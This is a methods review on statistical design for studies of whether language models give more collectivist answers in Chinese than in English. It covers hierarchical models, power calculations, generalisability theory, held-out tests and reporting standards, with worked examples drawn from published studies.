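Qwen's 0.567 would also be hard to interpret. Qwen could have rated only the situational statements higher, which would be a strong holistic effect, or it could have rated every statement higher, which would be a response habit. Hu and colleagues found that ERNIE rated both kinds of cause higher than GPT-4o did, with a larger difference for collective causes (3.17 against 2.81) and a slight one for individual causes (4.75 against 4.67).

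If Sun and Wang did reverse the dispositional ratings, a positive number means a more holistic answer. In that case, the average is good evidence against a general effect on attribution, and GPT and ERNIE moved slightly in the opposite direction from what Lu and colleagues found. Sun and Wang released their data and scripts on the Open Science Framework, a public archive. Averaging the situational and dispositional ratings separately, for each model and language, would show whether the dispositional ratings were reversed.

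## Hierarchical models and held-out tests

A claim that language models in general give more collectivist answers in Chinese extends to untested items and untested language models, so the analysis needs to treat both as samples. A hierarchical model does this by estimating the average language effect and how much it varies across items and across language models. A held-out test is a simpler check, in which the researcher leaves out some of the items, language models or languages and tries to predict their results from the rest.

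### The parts of a language effect

Suppose that every model in a study answers every item in both languages. The language effect for item i and model m is then

effect(i, m) = μ + a(i) + b(m) + c(i, m) + noise

Here μ is the average language effect over all items and models, a(i) is how far item i departs from that average in every model, and b(m) is how far model m departs from it on every item. The interaction, c(i, m), is the remaining departure specific to one combination of item and model. The noise is variation between runs.

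If μ is 0.5 points, the statement "I respect decisions made by my group" might add 0.3 because it works especially well in Chinese. One model's answers might change less in Chinese than other models' answers do, which subtracts 0.2. That model's training data might also include a Chinese textbook containing this statement, which adds 0.1. The effect for this item and model is then 0.7 points, plus noise.

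A hierarchical model treats the a values as draws from a bell curve centred on zero, does the same for b and c, and estimates how wide each curve is. The widths measure the heterogeneity and determine how uncertain μ is. With several languages, a researcher can add a term for each language's departure from the average, but two languages, English and Chinese, are too few to estimate how large these departures are.

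### The same 800 answers spent in two ways

For I items, M models and K runs of each item in each language, the variance of the average language effect is

item variance / I + model variance / M + interaction variance / (I × M) + 2 × run variance / (I × M × K)

As before, more runs reduce only the last term.

Suppose that the standard deviations are 0.6 points for items, 0.3 for models, 0.4 for the interaction and 0.5 for runs. A researcher can afford 800 answers in each language. One design uses four items, two models and 100 runs:

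0.36/4 + 0.09/2 + 0.16/8 + 0.50/800 ≈ 0.156

The standard error is the square root of this, about 0.39 points. The other design uses 40 items, ten models and two runs:

0.36/40 + 0.09/10 + 0.16/400 + 0.50/800 ≈ 0.019

The broad design has a standard error of about 0.14. If the true average effect is 0.5 points, the small design has about 24% power and the broad one about 95%, even when the researcher knows the four standard deviations in advance.

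Which standard error is right depends on the claim:

| The claim covers | Standard error: 4 items, 2 models, 100 runs | Standard error: 40 items, 10 models, 2 runs |
|---|---|---|
| These items and these models | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Other items, but only these models | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Other models, but only these items | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Other items and other models | 0.39 | 0.14 |

The two designs are equally precise about their own items and models. They differ as soon as the conclusion goes further.

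A researcher can't make up for too few models by adding items, or for too few items by adding models. The standard error for the widest claim stays above 0.21 with two models, however many items they answer, and above 0.30 with four items, however many models answer them.

Running 80 items once each on ten models would lower the standard error slightly further, to 0.12. But with a single run, a researcher can't tell an item that affects one model unusually from an answer that happened to come out high. Two or three runs of each item are enough to separate this item-by-model interaction from the noise.

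The formula also requires a statistical model in which the language effect can vary across items and models. Many analyses include only random intercepts, which let items and models differ in their average ratings. These analyses assume that switching to Chinese shifts ratings by the same amount for every item and model. Random slopes let that shift vary. In the four-item design, random intercepts alone would give a standard error of about 0.03 instead of 0.39.

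*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) includes a short program with random intercepts for items and sessions. It adds in a note that random slopes may also be needed, which matters more for a study of language effects than the program does.

### Partial pooling

A hierarchical model also gives an estimate for each item and each model, and these estimates differ from the raw figures. In the relationships experiment by Sun and Wang, GPT and Gemini both had a language effect of 0.23 points. But Gemini's effect varied more between scenarios, so its standard error was about 0.13, compared with 0.09 for GPT.

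One could accept both figures as they are, which ignores what the other six models did. One could also assume that all eight models share one effect and give each of them the average, −0.004. Partial pooling is a compromise, which moves each model's figure towards the average by an amount that depends on its noise:

pooled estimate = average + w × (model's own effect − average)

w = variance between models / (variance between models + squared standard error)

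In this experiment, w is about 0.73 for GPT and 0.56 for Gemini. GPT's estimate drops from 0.23 to 0.17, Gemini's from 0.23 to 0.13, and Kimi's goes from −0.30 to −0.21. Shrinking the estimates corrects some of the exaggeration that comes from picking out the most striking results in a small study.

Pooling barely changes a model's estimate when the data on that model are precise. Qwen's effect on attribution, for example, would only drop from 0.57 to 0.53. Pooling also assumes that the models' effects follow a single bell curve, so it is less trustworthy when one model's effect is far from the others, as Qwen's is. It doesn't make up for having few items either. In the four-item example with 100 runs, each item's effect is already estimated so precisely that pooling would barely change it, and the average would be as uncertain as before.

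### Generalisability theory

Educational researchers have long used generalisability theory to split test scores into such parts. They ask how well a score from one set of conditions would hold under others they would have accepted just as readily. A first study estimates how much variance each source contributes. A second step, the decision study, uses those estimates to predict how reliable other designs would be.

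*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026), a tutorial for applied linguists, shows the method with simulated data, so its numbers are illustrative and can't show how real models behave. In the simulation, 120 learners of English write to a professor to ask for more time. Three language models score each request from 0 to 5 for how appropriate it is. Each model scores every request five times with each of four wordings of the scoring instructions, which makes 7,200 scores.

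Repeated runs with the same model and wording agree very well, with a median reliability of .93. Most studies would stop there. But the variances give a different picture:

| Source of variation | Variance |
|---|---|
| Real differences between requests | 1.089 |
| Wordings rank the requests differently | 0.052 |
| Models rank the requests differently | 0.154 |
| Combinations of wording and model rank them differently | 0.072 |
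| Runs and remaining noise | 0.108 |

These add up to 1.475. The generalisability of a single score is the share of this total that reflects real differences between requests, 1.089 / 1.475 ≈ .74. If we only repeat the runs, the next three rows also count as signal, because the same model with the same wording repeats its peculiar judgments. The share is then 1.367 / 1.475 ≈ .93.

Using five runs instead of one raises the .74 only to .78. Four scores reach .88 if they come from two models with two wordings each, and .84 if they come from one model with four wordings. Running all three models only once on each of the four wordings gives .93, or .98 if the researcher treats the three models as a fixed factor and makes no claim about other models.

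The same reasoning applies to ranking models by their language effect. With the standard deviations from the 800-answer example, four items and 100 runs would give a ranking that is almost perfectly reliable across repeated runs (.99), but its generalisability to four new items would be only .69. With 40 items and two runs, generalisability to new items would be .90.

These coefficients measure how well a study can distinguish between models. If all models had the same language effect, the coefficient would be zero, even if the study estimated the average effect very precisely. A claim about the average effect should be judged by its standard error instead.

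Kishore also built a bias into the simulation. The language models give higher scores to longer requests than human raters do, by 0.23 points per standard deviation of length. This bias doesn't show up in any measure of reliability or agreement, only when Kishore compares the gap between model and human scores with request length. A generalisability study could likewise miss a tendency to pick higher numbers in Chinese, because every item and every model might share it.

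### What real data add to the simulation

*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) applied the method to 350,000 real judgments. Nine AI judges scored the answers of 42 systems (14 models, each with three prompt set-ups). Some judges favoured particular systems, and adding questions does not reduce this error when there is only one judge. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, the generalisability of one judge's scores could not exceed 0.60 when all nine judges counted as acceptable. When only the six current models counted, the limit was just under 0.80.

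This matters for cultural studies in which an AI system scores open-ended answers. Won and Hu used 600 questions and eight models, but GPT-4o alone rated how attuned the answers were. If GPT-4o rates some models' translated answers too harshly, a second judge would help but more questions would not. But Anand's limits apply to scores on a scale. When the judges instead chose the better of two answers, nearly all of this error disappeared, though the answer shown first had an advantage of 8.6 percentage points.

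Anand also found that the service that passed requests to the judges stored their replies and returned an exact copy of the earlier reply for 99.8% of repeated requests. This made the run variance appear to be zero. Repeating an item 100 times through such a service gives only one independent answer.

Spreading a test over more models doesn't always help as much as it does in Kishore's simulation. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) had 16 models rate transcripts of primary school mathematics lessons, and compared the ratings with how much the teachers' pupils later learned. The choice of model and prompt accounted for only 15% of the variation in the error. The models mostly made the same mistakes, and combining their ratings weakened the match with learning. Agreement between many models can therefore come from a shared error, which a generalisability study would count as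 signal.

How well a study can separate sources of variance depends on its analysis. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for testing which brands models recommend, proposes a decision study to determine whether a test needs more runs or more models. But the variances it reports come from a simpler analysis that treats each combination of model and prompt as one unit. This analysis can show whether more runs would help, but it can't separate variance between models from variance between prompts.

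Nguyen and Ahmad made a similar split for their cultural map, but they added the standard deviations of the noise sources together, which they describe as a deliberate upper bound. If the sources are independent, their variances should be added instead, which would lower the ratio of noise to signal for GPT-4o's answers on national goals from 2.3 to 1.8. Averaging over all 30 instructions would shrink the instruction noise from 1.14 to about 0.21, if the instructions behave like independent draws.

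### Mixed-effects studies of culture

A mixed-effects model is a hierarchical model with both fixed and random factors. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, used one to test whether LLMs that are better at a language also come closer to the values of its speakers. They tested three Gemma models from Google and three generations of GPT in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese.

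Each prompt asked a model to imagine a survey of several people on a topic and write down the replies, rather than give its own opinion. GPT-3.5 then labelled each reply as for or against. The researchers measured how closely the share in favour matched the share in the World Values Survey and a related European survey across topics. The prompts named no country, so their language was the only cultural cue.

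In Rystrøm and colleagues' regression, each model has its own random intercept. The slope, which links skill in a language to cultural alignment, is a fixed effect estimated separately for each model family in each language. For Gemma, the slope was positive in all four languages. For the GPT models, it was positive in English (0.11, p = 0.04), indistinguishable from zero in Portuguese (0.089) and Danish (0.009), and negative in Dutch (−0.19, p = 0.004). The published version added OLMo, an open model family from the American institute AI2, whose results were also inconsistent.

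The p-values for single languages are probably too small. Each family has three models in the first version, so each slope is fitted to only three levels of skill. The random intercept accounts for a model being better aligned in general, but not for it being unusually good or bad in Dutch. A single GPT model that does badly in Dutch could produce the negative slope.

The overall conclusion that skill in a language doesn't reliably bring cultural alignment is safer, because it rests on the disagreement between model families. If the researchers had tested only Gemma, they would have found a consistent benefit. They also found that a model's consistency from one prompt to the next predicted alignment better than its language skills did, partly because noisy answers can't correlate strongly with anything.

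*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* used mixed-effects models to check an earlier analysis that had treated its 837 answers as independent. The outcome was how far a model's advice departed from the values of the user's country. Answers to the same prompt correlated at 0.27, and answers for the same country at 0.19.

The paper calls this clustering moderate, but it greatly reduces precision. If the answers are spread evenly across the ten dilemmas, a correlation of 0.27 makes 837 answers equivalent to about 36 independent ones. Claude's average departure was still large enough to remain significant. However, the check grouped answers by prompt, by country or by the combination of the two, and never treated prompts and countries as separate sources of variation in the same analysis. It also covered only the average departure, not the much smaller language effect.

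### Why two or three models are not enough

A hierarchical model needs an estimate of how much the language effect varies between AI models, and data from only a few of them can't provide one. The next table shows how far the true standard deviation could be from an observed value of 0.3 points. It assumes that the effects follow a bell curve and that each AI model's effect is known exactly.

| Models | 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation (points) |
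|---|---|
| 2 | 0.13 to 9.6 |
| 3 | 0.16 to 1.9 |
| 5 | 0.18 to 0.86 |
| 8 | 0.20 to 0.61 |
| 20 | 0.23 to 0.44 |

With two models, the interval extends beyond anything possible on a seven-point scale. Kishore's simulation has the same problem with three models, whose variance in scoring strictness is estimated at 0.077 with an interval from 0.020 to 4.136. Software often gives only a single figure for such a variance, without an interval. Sometimes that figure is zero, and the analysis then treats the models as identical and reports a standard error that is far too small.

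*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* advises researchers to treat results from fewer than five models as describing only those models, because no standard correction works reliably with so few.

Bayesian analysis offers a partial remedy. The researcher chooses a prior, the starting range of plausible values that the data then update. Gelman (2006), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, examined attempts to avoid this choice by using a flat prior, which treats every standard deviation as equally plausible. With one or two groups, the calculation breaks down and in effect gives an infinite estimate of the variation. A usable estimate requires at least three groups.

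The choice of prior can matter even with eight groups. Gelman tried three priors meant to be neutral on results from coaching programmes for a university entrance test in eight schools, and they gave visibly different estimates of how much the programmes' effects varied. For small numbers of groups, Gelman recommends priors that rule out absurd values but still allow fairly large ones. On a seven-point scale, for instance, a language effect can't exceed six points, so a standard deviation of 9.6 between models is impossible.

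How much this helps with two models is easy to calculate. Take the earlier pair, with precisely measured language effects of 0.5 and 0.4 points. A half-normal prior, the right half of a bell curve, treats small variation between models as more plausible than large variation, and its scale determines how quickly the plausibility drops. The 95% interval for the average effect in all models then depends on the scale:

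| Scale of the prior (points) | 95% interval for the average effect |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 to 0.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.8 |
| 1 | −0.5 to 1.4 |

All three rows use the same data, but a researcher who starts out believing that models hardly differ will conclude that the effect is general, while one who is open to large differences will not. If earlier studies of many models support a scale of 0.1, the narrow interval is justified. A prior can incorporate such evidence, exclude impossible values and keep the calculation stable, but it can't provide information about models that nobody has tested.

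### HiBayES

Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) developed *HiBayES*, a Bayesian framework of this kind for AI testing, at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. It handles nested data, such as runs within items, items within topics and topics within broader fields. The software works with logs from Inspect, the institute's testing tool. Its main selling point is stable estimates with fewer than 20 data points per test, which matters when a single complex task can cost hundreds of dollars to run.

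A hierarchical model can keep the task with the most items from dominating the overall result, which could help cultural studies. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got about 47% of 1,257 coding items and 84% of 6,768 reasoning items right. The plain average over all the items is about 78%, because most of them tested reasoning, while the hierarchical model's overall estimate is about 66%, halfway between the two fields. In the GPT and ERNIE study, the three collectivism questionnaires had 21 items and the syllogisms had four. Pooling all the items would therefore mostly measure agreement with statements about groups, while a hierarchical model could estimate a separate level for each task.

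The same example also shows how a prior can dominate the data. The framework expresses success rates as log-odds, and the two fields differ by about 1.8. But the prior for the variation between fields puts 95% of its weight on standard deviations below 0.2. By a rough calculation, combining the prior with the data gives a standard deviation of about 0.35, while the observed one is nearly 1.3. This low estimate hardly affects the results for coding and reasoning, which rest on thousands of items, but it would make a forecast for a third field much too confident.

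Luettgau and colleagues also suggest concluding that two models perform equally well when the narrower of their two intervals lies entirely within the wider one. This rule is too lenient because two models tested on very little data have wide intervals, and one can easily fall within the other. Collecting less data would therefore make it easier to conclude that the models are equal. An equivalence test with a smallest effect of interest avoids this problem and also works with Bayesian intervals.

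### Leaving out a run, an item, a task, a model or a language

All these calculations depend on assumptions about bell curves and random samples, but cross-validation relies on them less. The researcher divides the data into parts, called folds, and predicts each fold using only the others. Sun and Wang recommend cross-validation to researchers in this field but report none of their own.

The word covers very different tests, depending on what a fold contains:

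| Left out | What a successful prediction supports |
|---|---|
| Some runs | The same model would answer the same item in the same way again |
| An item | The effect extends to similar items (premise 1) |
| A task | The effect extends to other measures of the trait (premise 2) |
| A model | The effect extends to other models (premise 3) |
| A language | The pattern extends to other languages, which premise 4 would lead one to expect |

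In the earlier four-item example, the items' language effects are −0.2, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.2 points. If the researcher splits the 100 runs per language in half, the average effect in one half predicts the average in the other to within about 0.07 points. Predicting each item's effect from the other three gives a typical error of 0.69 points. Assuming that language has no effect gives an error of 0.72 points, so the other items barely improve the prediction.

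In the GPT and ERNIE study, the results of any six tasks correctly predict the direction of the seventh. The three collectivism questionnaires should count as one fold. The attribution and syllogism tasks are the most useful to hold out, because a general preference for higher numbers in Chinese can't easily explain their results.

**Models.** In the critique's attribution experiment, the average language effect over eight models is 0.023 points. Without Qwen, it is about −0.055:

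(8 × 0.023 − 0.567) / 7 ≈ −0.055

Leaving out any one of the other seven models gives an average between 0.02 and 0.05, so only removing Qwen changes its sign. The average stays close to zero in every case, which supports Sun and Wang's view that there is no large general effect on this measure. But Qwen's effect of 0.567 is well outside the 95% prediction interval for a new model based on the other seven, which runs from about −0.28 to 0.17. That is no reason to exclude Qwen, because a claim about models in general has to cover models like it.

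A fairer test is to leave out each model in turn and predict its attribution effect from the average of the other seven. The typical error is 0.25 points. Guessing zero gives a smaller error, 0.22 points, so the language effects of other models don't help predict that of a new one.

By contrast, Won and Hu's eight models gave answers that were less attuned to feelings and relationships in other languages than in English, by 0.38 standard units on average. Predicting each model's difference from those of the other seven gives a typical error of 0.31, compared with 0.47 for predicting no difference. So these models share an effect, whatever its cause, and a held-out test can detect it with only eight models.

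Rystrøm and colleagues' results for the GPT models allow a test that holds out one language. The slopes for English, Portuguese and Danish average about 0.07, which would suggest a small positive slope in Dutch, but the Dutch slope was −0.19. This test is impossible with only English and Chinese, because leaving out either language leaves no language effect to measure.

### Why related items belong in the same fold

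A held-out test is valid only if the part left out is really new. Suppose a researcher writes ten stories and makes ten versions of each by changing names and details. If the researcher assigns the 100 items to folds at random, nearly every held-out item will have other versions of the same story among the remaining items. The statistical model can then estimate each story's effect from those versions and use it to predict the held-out one.

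Random folds are more misleading when the versions of a story are more similar. If the versions correlate at 0.74, as Qiu found for mathematics problems from the same template, a hierarchical model whose training data included nine versions of a story would predict the tenth with a typical error of about 0.54 standard deviations, compared with about 1.04 for a new story. Random folds would therefore make the predictions look roughly twice as accurate as they would be on new material.

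The remedy is to keep all versions of a story in one fold. In Sun and Wang's experiments, that means holding out all four statements about an attribution story together, and keeping the neutral version of a scenario with the version that includes a reminder that people change. The English and Chinese wordings of an item, and all its runs, also belong in the same fold. Splitting the spreadsheet rows at random would break up all of these groups.

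Related models also need to be held out together. Won and Hu's sample includes three versions of Gemma, two of Qwen and two of GPT. Leaving out all of a developer's models at once gives a typical error of 0.28, about the same as before, so the shared effect here doesn't depend on predicting one Gemma model from another.

Leaving out a model doesn't test new items if the remaining models answered the same ones. An item with an unusually large language effect in every model would raise both the prediction and the result. To test a claim about new items and new models together, the researcher has to leave out a group of items and a group of models, estimate the effect only from the remaining models' answers to the remaining items, and compare that estimate with the effect in the left-out models' answers to the left-out items.

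## Standards for the number of items, models and languages

No official body or journal appears to set a minimum number of items, models or languages for studies of culture in AI models. Existing guidance either recommends a way to choose the number of items or lists details to report, and it hardly covers how to choose models.

### Official guidance and journal checklists

The official advice with the widest backing is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. The network advises evaluators to decide on the number of items with a power analysis where possible, to use varied items, to run each one several times, and to report standard errors or intervals. It does not specify a number of items, and it accepts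 that evaluators will have to weigh power against cost.

The advice is voluntary and doesn't extend to cultural claims. It is mainly for outside organisations that use existing benchmarks to test what models can do. It excludes "propensity evaluations", which measure how likely a model is to respond in a certain way, so it doesn't cover tests for collectivist leanings. It also doesn't cover how to interpret results or how many models a general claim requires.

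In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft of voluntary practices, introduced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from February 2026, is more useful for this dispute. It separates a model's accuracy on the items in a benchmark from its accuracy on all similar items, which is the distinction between a fixed and a random factor. In tests of 22 models, some pairs differed significantly in accuracy on the benchmark items but not in accuracy on all similar items. NIST suggests hierarchical statistical models for claims about all similar items, but says no single formula suits every evaluation. Its method treats the items as a sample, but each accuracy figure still describes one named model.

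The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to an obligation. According to the International Network, it requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. But the code is for companies that develop general-purpose models, not academic researchers.

*Nature Human Behaviour*, which published the GPT and ERNIE study, has also published two sets of advice. One is a comment by Anna Ivanova, which Georgia Tech (2025) announced in January 2025, that lists 14 methodological considerations for studying the cognitive abilities of models. This seems to be the comment that Sun and Wang said the original study ignored. The journal declined their critique, so it probably doesn't require studies to follow the considerations.

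The second is GUIDE-LLM, a checklist that Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues published in July 2026 in *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*. A panel of 68 experts rated candidate entries, and 80 experts then voted on a revised list. The 14 entries that won more than two thirds of the vote list details for researchers to report, such as the exact model version, settings, number of runs, prompts and code. None concerns the number of test items. Two entries about justifying the choice of model and comparing it with others fell short of the threshold and are now optional. One of these concerns whether a conclusion is unique to one model or extends to others, which is the question behind premise 3.

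The clearest figure for models is still the threshold of five in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*.

### What recent studies have used

The study with the most languages is *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025), in which Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues gave ten models the 24 questions of the Values Survey Module in 20 languages. In each language, each model answered every question three times as an average person from each of 20 countries, at temperature 0, for a total of 288,000 answers. The earlier studies they review were narrower in at least one respect. One covered 107 countries, but only in English and with three GPT models, while another used five languages and a single model.

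*The American Ghost in the Machine* (Luther and Brown, December 2025) reported results for eight models on the same 24 questions. Each model answered 50 times for each of six countries and 50 times with no country named.

| Study | Items | Models | Languages | Statistical method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | 4 to 12 per task | 2 | 2 | Tests that apparently count 100 runs per language as the sample |
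| Sun and Wang | 30 to 60 in the main experiments | 8 | 2 | Tests on pooled ratings |
| Hu and colleagues | 8 tasks | 2, plus 2 image generators | 2 | Tests on 100 runs per condition |
| Nguyen and Ahmad | 10 | 12 | 1 | Ratio of noise to differences between models |
| Sukiennik and colleagues | 24 | 10 | 20 | Averages and correlations |
| Luther and Brown | 24 | 8 | 1 | Distances between average scores |
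| *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* | 10 dilemmas | 3 | 9 | Mixed-effects models |
| Pothugunta and Lalor | 146 | 10 | 1 | Cultural consensus theory |
| Won and Hu | 600 | 8 | 13 | Tests on individual responses |

Most of these studies use far more models than the GPT and ERNIE study did, but many of the models are related. Sukiennik and colleagues tested five Chinese models, three of which are sizes of Qwen2.5, and five American models, three of which are versions of GPT. They found that American models matched China better when the prompt was in Chinese, while Chinese models showed the opposite trend. Because most of the Chinese models are Qwen models, their trend could be largely specific to Qwen.

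The number of items can also be misleading. The Values Survey Module has four questions per dimension, so those 288,000 answers include answers to only four different questions about individualism, no more than in the smallest tasks in the GPT and ERNIE study.

None of the nine studies appears to use a standard error that treats both items and models as samples. Readers would have to calculate one themselves to know how far a result might extend to other items and models.

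### Fifty runs and fifty people

Luther and Brown ran each combination of model and country 50 times because Hofstede recommends 50 respondents from each population for this survey. But averaging 50 people with different opinions gets reasonably close to their country's average, whereas repeated runs, like Mei's repeated answers, only measure more precisely how one respondent answers.

The survey's scoring formula shows how much this matters. For individualism it is

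35 × (m04 − m01) + 35 × (m09 − m06) + constant

where m04 is the average answer to question 4 on a five-point scale, and so on. Suppose that answers have a standard deviation of 1 point between people and 0.3 between runs. If the answers to the four questions are independent, the standard error of the score is 9.9 points with 50 people and 3.0 with 50 runs. The model's score looks three times as precise.

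But if a small change in wording moved the model's average on one of these questions by half a point, the score would move by 17.5 points. In the study, a model is strongly aligned with a country if their scores differ by an average of less than 15 points per dimension. Luther and Brown recommend larger populations for future work, since real surveys average over hundreds of respondents. Running a model 500 times would cut the standard error from 3.0 to 0.9, but it would not reduce the 17.5-point shift caused by the change in wording.

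They also set the temperature to its maximum so that the answers would vary as they do among people. More randomness does not add more points of view, and it can distort the averages. If all five answers became equally likely, the average for every question would be 3, both differences in the formula would be zero, and every country would get the same score. Real maximum settings do not make the answers equally likely, but they do bring their probabilities closer together.

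Hofstede also recommends comparing at least ten populations. Luther and Brown count 56, one for each combination of model and prompt, but these come from only eight models by five companies. Their main result about country prompts still seems reasonably well supported if each model is counted once. Seven of the eight models moved closer to the requested countries overall, which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.07 in a sign test, or a one-sided p-value of 0.035 if they predicted the direction.

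### The 1,000-question rule

Miller suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000 questions, based on the earlier example that needed 969. The example's inputs, which Miller calls fictional but reasonable, include independent questions, no noise between runs, and a standard deviation of about 33 percentage points for the difference between the two models on a single question. The gap of three percentage points is therefore about 0.09 standard deviations.

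Few cultural claims depend on an effect that small. The next table applies the same formula to a language effect on a seven-point scale, with a small correction for the t-distribution. It assumes that the language effect has a standard deviation of 0.6 points across items, as in the earlier example, and that there are enough runs to make run-to-run noise negligible.

| Smallest effect to detect (points) | Items needed for 80% power |
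|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14 |
| 0.3 | 34 |
| 0.2 | 73 |
| 0.1 | 285 |
| 0.05 | 1,132 |

A researcher who cares about half a point doesn't need anything like 1,000 items. These figures are for a claim about one model, though.

Even in tests of ability, 1,000 questions may be too few. Chandrahas compared the scores of nine models on MMLU, a benchmark with 14,042 questions. After a correction for all 36 pairwise comparisons, three of the eight gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not significant. The smallest gap was 0.8 percentage points. Comparing the models question by question might have shown more of the gaps to be significant, but the results for individual questions were not public.

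The assumption of independent questions is also hard to meet. Miller treats translations of the same question as one group. The mathematics benchmark MGSM has 2,500 questions but only 250 groups, and accounting for this grouping raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 percentage points. So 100 collectivism statements translated into ten languages still count as only 100 items. Probably no one could write 1,000 really different ones. If a researcher made 20 versions of each of 50 scenarios, and the versions correlated at 0.3, the 1,000 items would provide about as much information as 150 independent ones.

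Unlike a mathematics question, which has a right answer, a collectivism item counts as collectivist only because researchers have reason to think so. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Conclusion* argues that establishing whether a benchmark measures what it is supposed to measure takes theory and knowledge of the subject as well as statistics.

### Methods for 15 to 100 items

Most cultural studies use between four and 1,000 items, and until recently they had little advice on which statistical methods to use. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tried to fill this gap in September with free software called evalstats. Arawjo simulated tests with fewer than 100 items, using right-or-wrong answers, continuous scores and five-point ratings, to find which intervals contain the true value as often as they should. The software then picks a method to suit the data.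 For two sets of ratings of the same items, such as one in English and one in Chinese, it uses a Bayesian interval and calculates the p-value with a test based on the ranks of the differences.

The evalstats software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. Arawjo describes this limit as only loosely based on the simulations, so 15 is a minimum rather than a recommended number. In the earlier example, 15 items would give a minimum detectable effect of about 0.47 points. By Sun and Wang's count, no task in the GPT and ERNIE study had more than 12 items, so the software would not analyse any of them separately, though it would analyse Sun and Wang's own four experiments.

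Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 items. A bootstrap draws many new samples from the observed items, allowing repeats, and uses the spread of their averages as the interval. The four language effects in the earlier example (−0.2, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.2) allow 256 such samples, and the middle 95% of their averages runs from about 0.03 to 0.98. This interval excludes zero, whereas the t-based one, from −0.45 to 1.45, does not. The bootstrap interval is too narrow partly because resampling can never produce an effect more extreme than the original four.

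In the simulations, bootstrap intervals were too narrow in almost all settings. For right-or-wrong answers to the same items under two conditions, none of them reached nominal coverage, even with 100 items. An older formula by Bonett and Price did better on such paired answers, and its worst cases were also better than those of the Bayesian method Bowyer and colleagues had proposed. The formula would suit syllogisms answered in two languages.

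Arawjo warns mainly about AI judges. Researchers often check a judge against some human ratings, find close agreement, and then run their tests on the judge's scores. On rating scales, the risk of false positives was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90 by several common measures, a level many would call almost perfect. This is probably because a consistent judge adds little random noise, so even a slight bias, such as scoring stiffly translated answers too low, becomes statistically significant.

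The software can correct for this if people score a random sample of the answers. It uses the gap between their scores and the judge's to adjust the results for the rest. The correction needs at least 50 answers, 15 of them with human scores. A study in 13 languages could need raters who speak each one.

Arawjo leaves construct validity and the choice of items to other work. The software can compare several models, but it treats them as the only models of interest, so it helps with premise 1 but not premise 3.

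### A minimum report for a cultural claim

The *GUIDE-LLM* template by Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026) covers exact versions, settings, prompts and code. A claim about culture also needs details that show how far the result generalises. The next table lists a minimum set of these details, with examples from a hypothetical study of collectivism that uses 40 items, ten models and two runs.

| What to report | Example |
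|---|---|
| Population of items | Statements about loyalty to family, friends, colleagues and country, ten of each |
| Population of models | The most widely used chat models on a stated date, one per company |
| Unit of analysis | One language effect for each item and model, with both as random factors |
| Power | 95% for an average effect of 0.5 points, with standard deviations taken from a pilot study |
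| Materials | Every item in both languages, the translation procedure, the full prompts and the raw answers |
| Versions | The dated version, provider and settings of each model, and the dates of the runs |
| Results | The language effect and standard error for every model, the average for every item, and a prediction interval for a new model |

Sun and Wang's study comes closer to this than the original study does, mainly because they released their data and scripts. The checklist did not exist when either study came out.

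Raw answers matter more for AI models than for many other subjects because companies can withdraw a model without notice, as Feuerriegel and colleagues point out. After that, nobody can repeat the runs to fill in a missing average. Some newer models, such as GPT-5, also no longer let users choose the temperature, so researchers cannot exactly repeat a study at temperature 0 on them.

The usual objection to large designs is their cost, which comes mainly from the items rather than the models' answers. The hypothetical study needs no more answers than a study with four items, two models and 100 runs, but someone has to write the items, translate them, check the translations and, ideally, collect answers from people in each country. The Values Survey Module is popular largely because it comes with human scores for many countries, which made the comparison across 20 countries possible. A researcher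 with 60 new items would have no such scores to compare the models with. The 24 established questions may well be the better choice for testing whether a model resembles the people of a country, while 60 new ones would be better for measuring a language effect.

Models have also probably seen established items in training. The *GUIDE-LLM* template suggests rephrasing them, but a rephrased item is no longer the one that psychologists validated. The International Network suggests keeping questions private, which prevents other researchers from checking them. Researchers can avoid part of this problem by writing new items and publishing them after the last run. A dated model version can't have learned from items that appeared after its training. Later models could, so follow-up studies would need some new items.

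Teams that can't afford this can make a narrower claim. Twelve items and two models are enough for a useful paper on how those two models answer one kind of question in English and Chinese, as long as the title and abstract name the models and the task.
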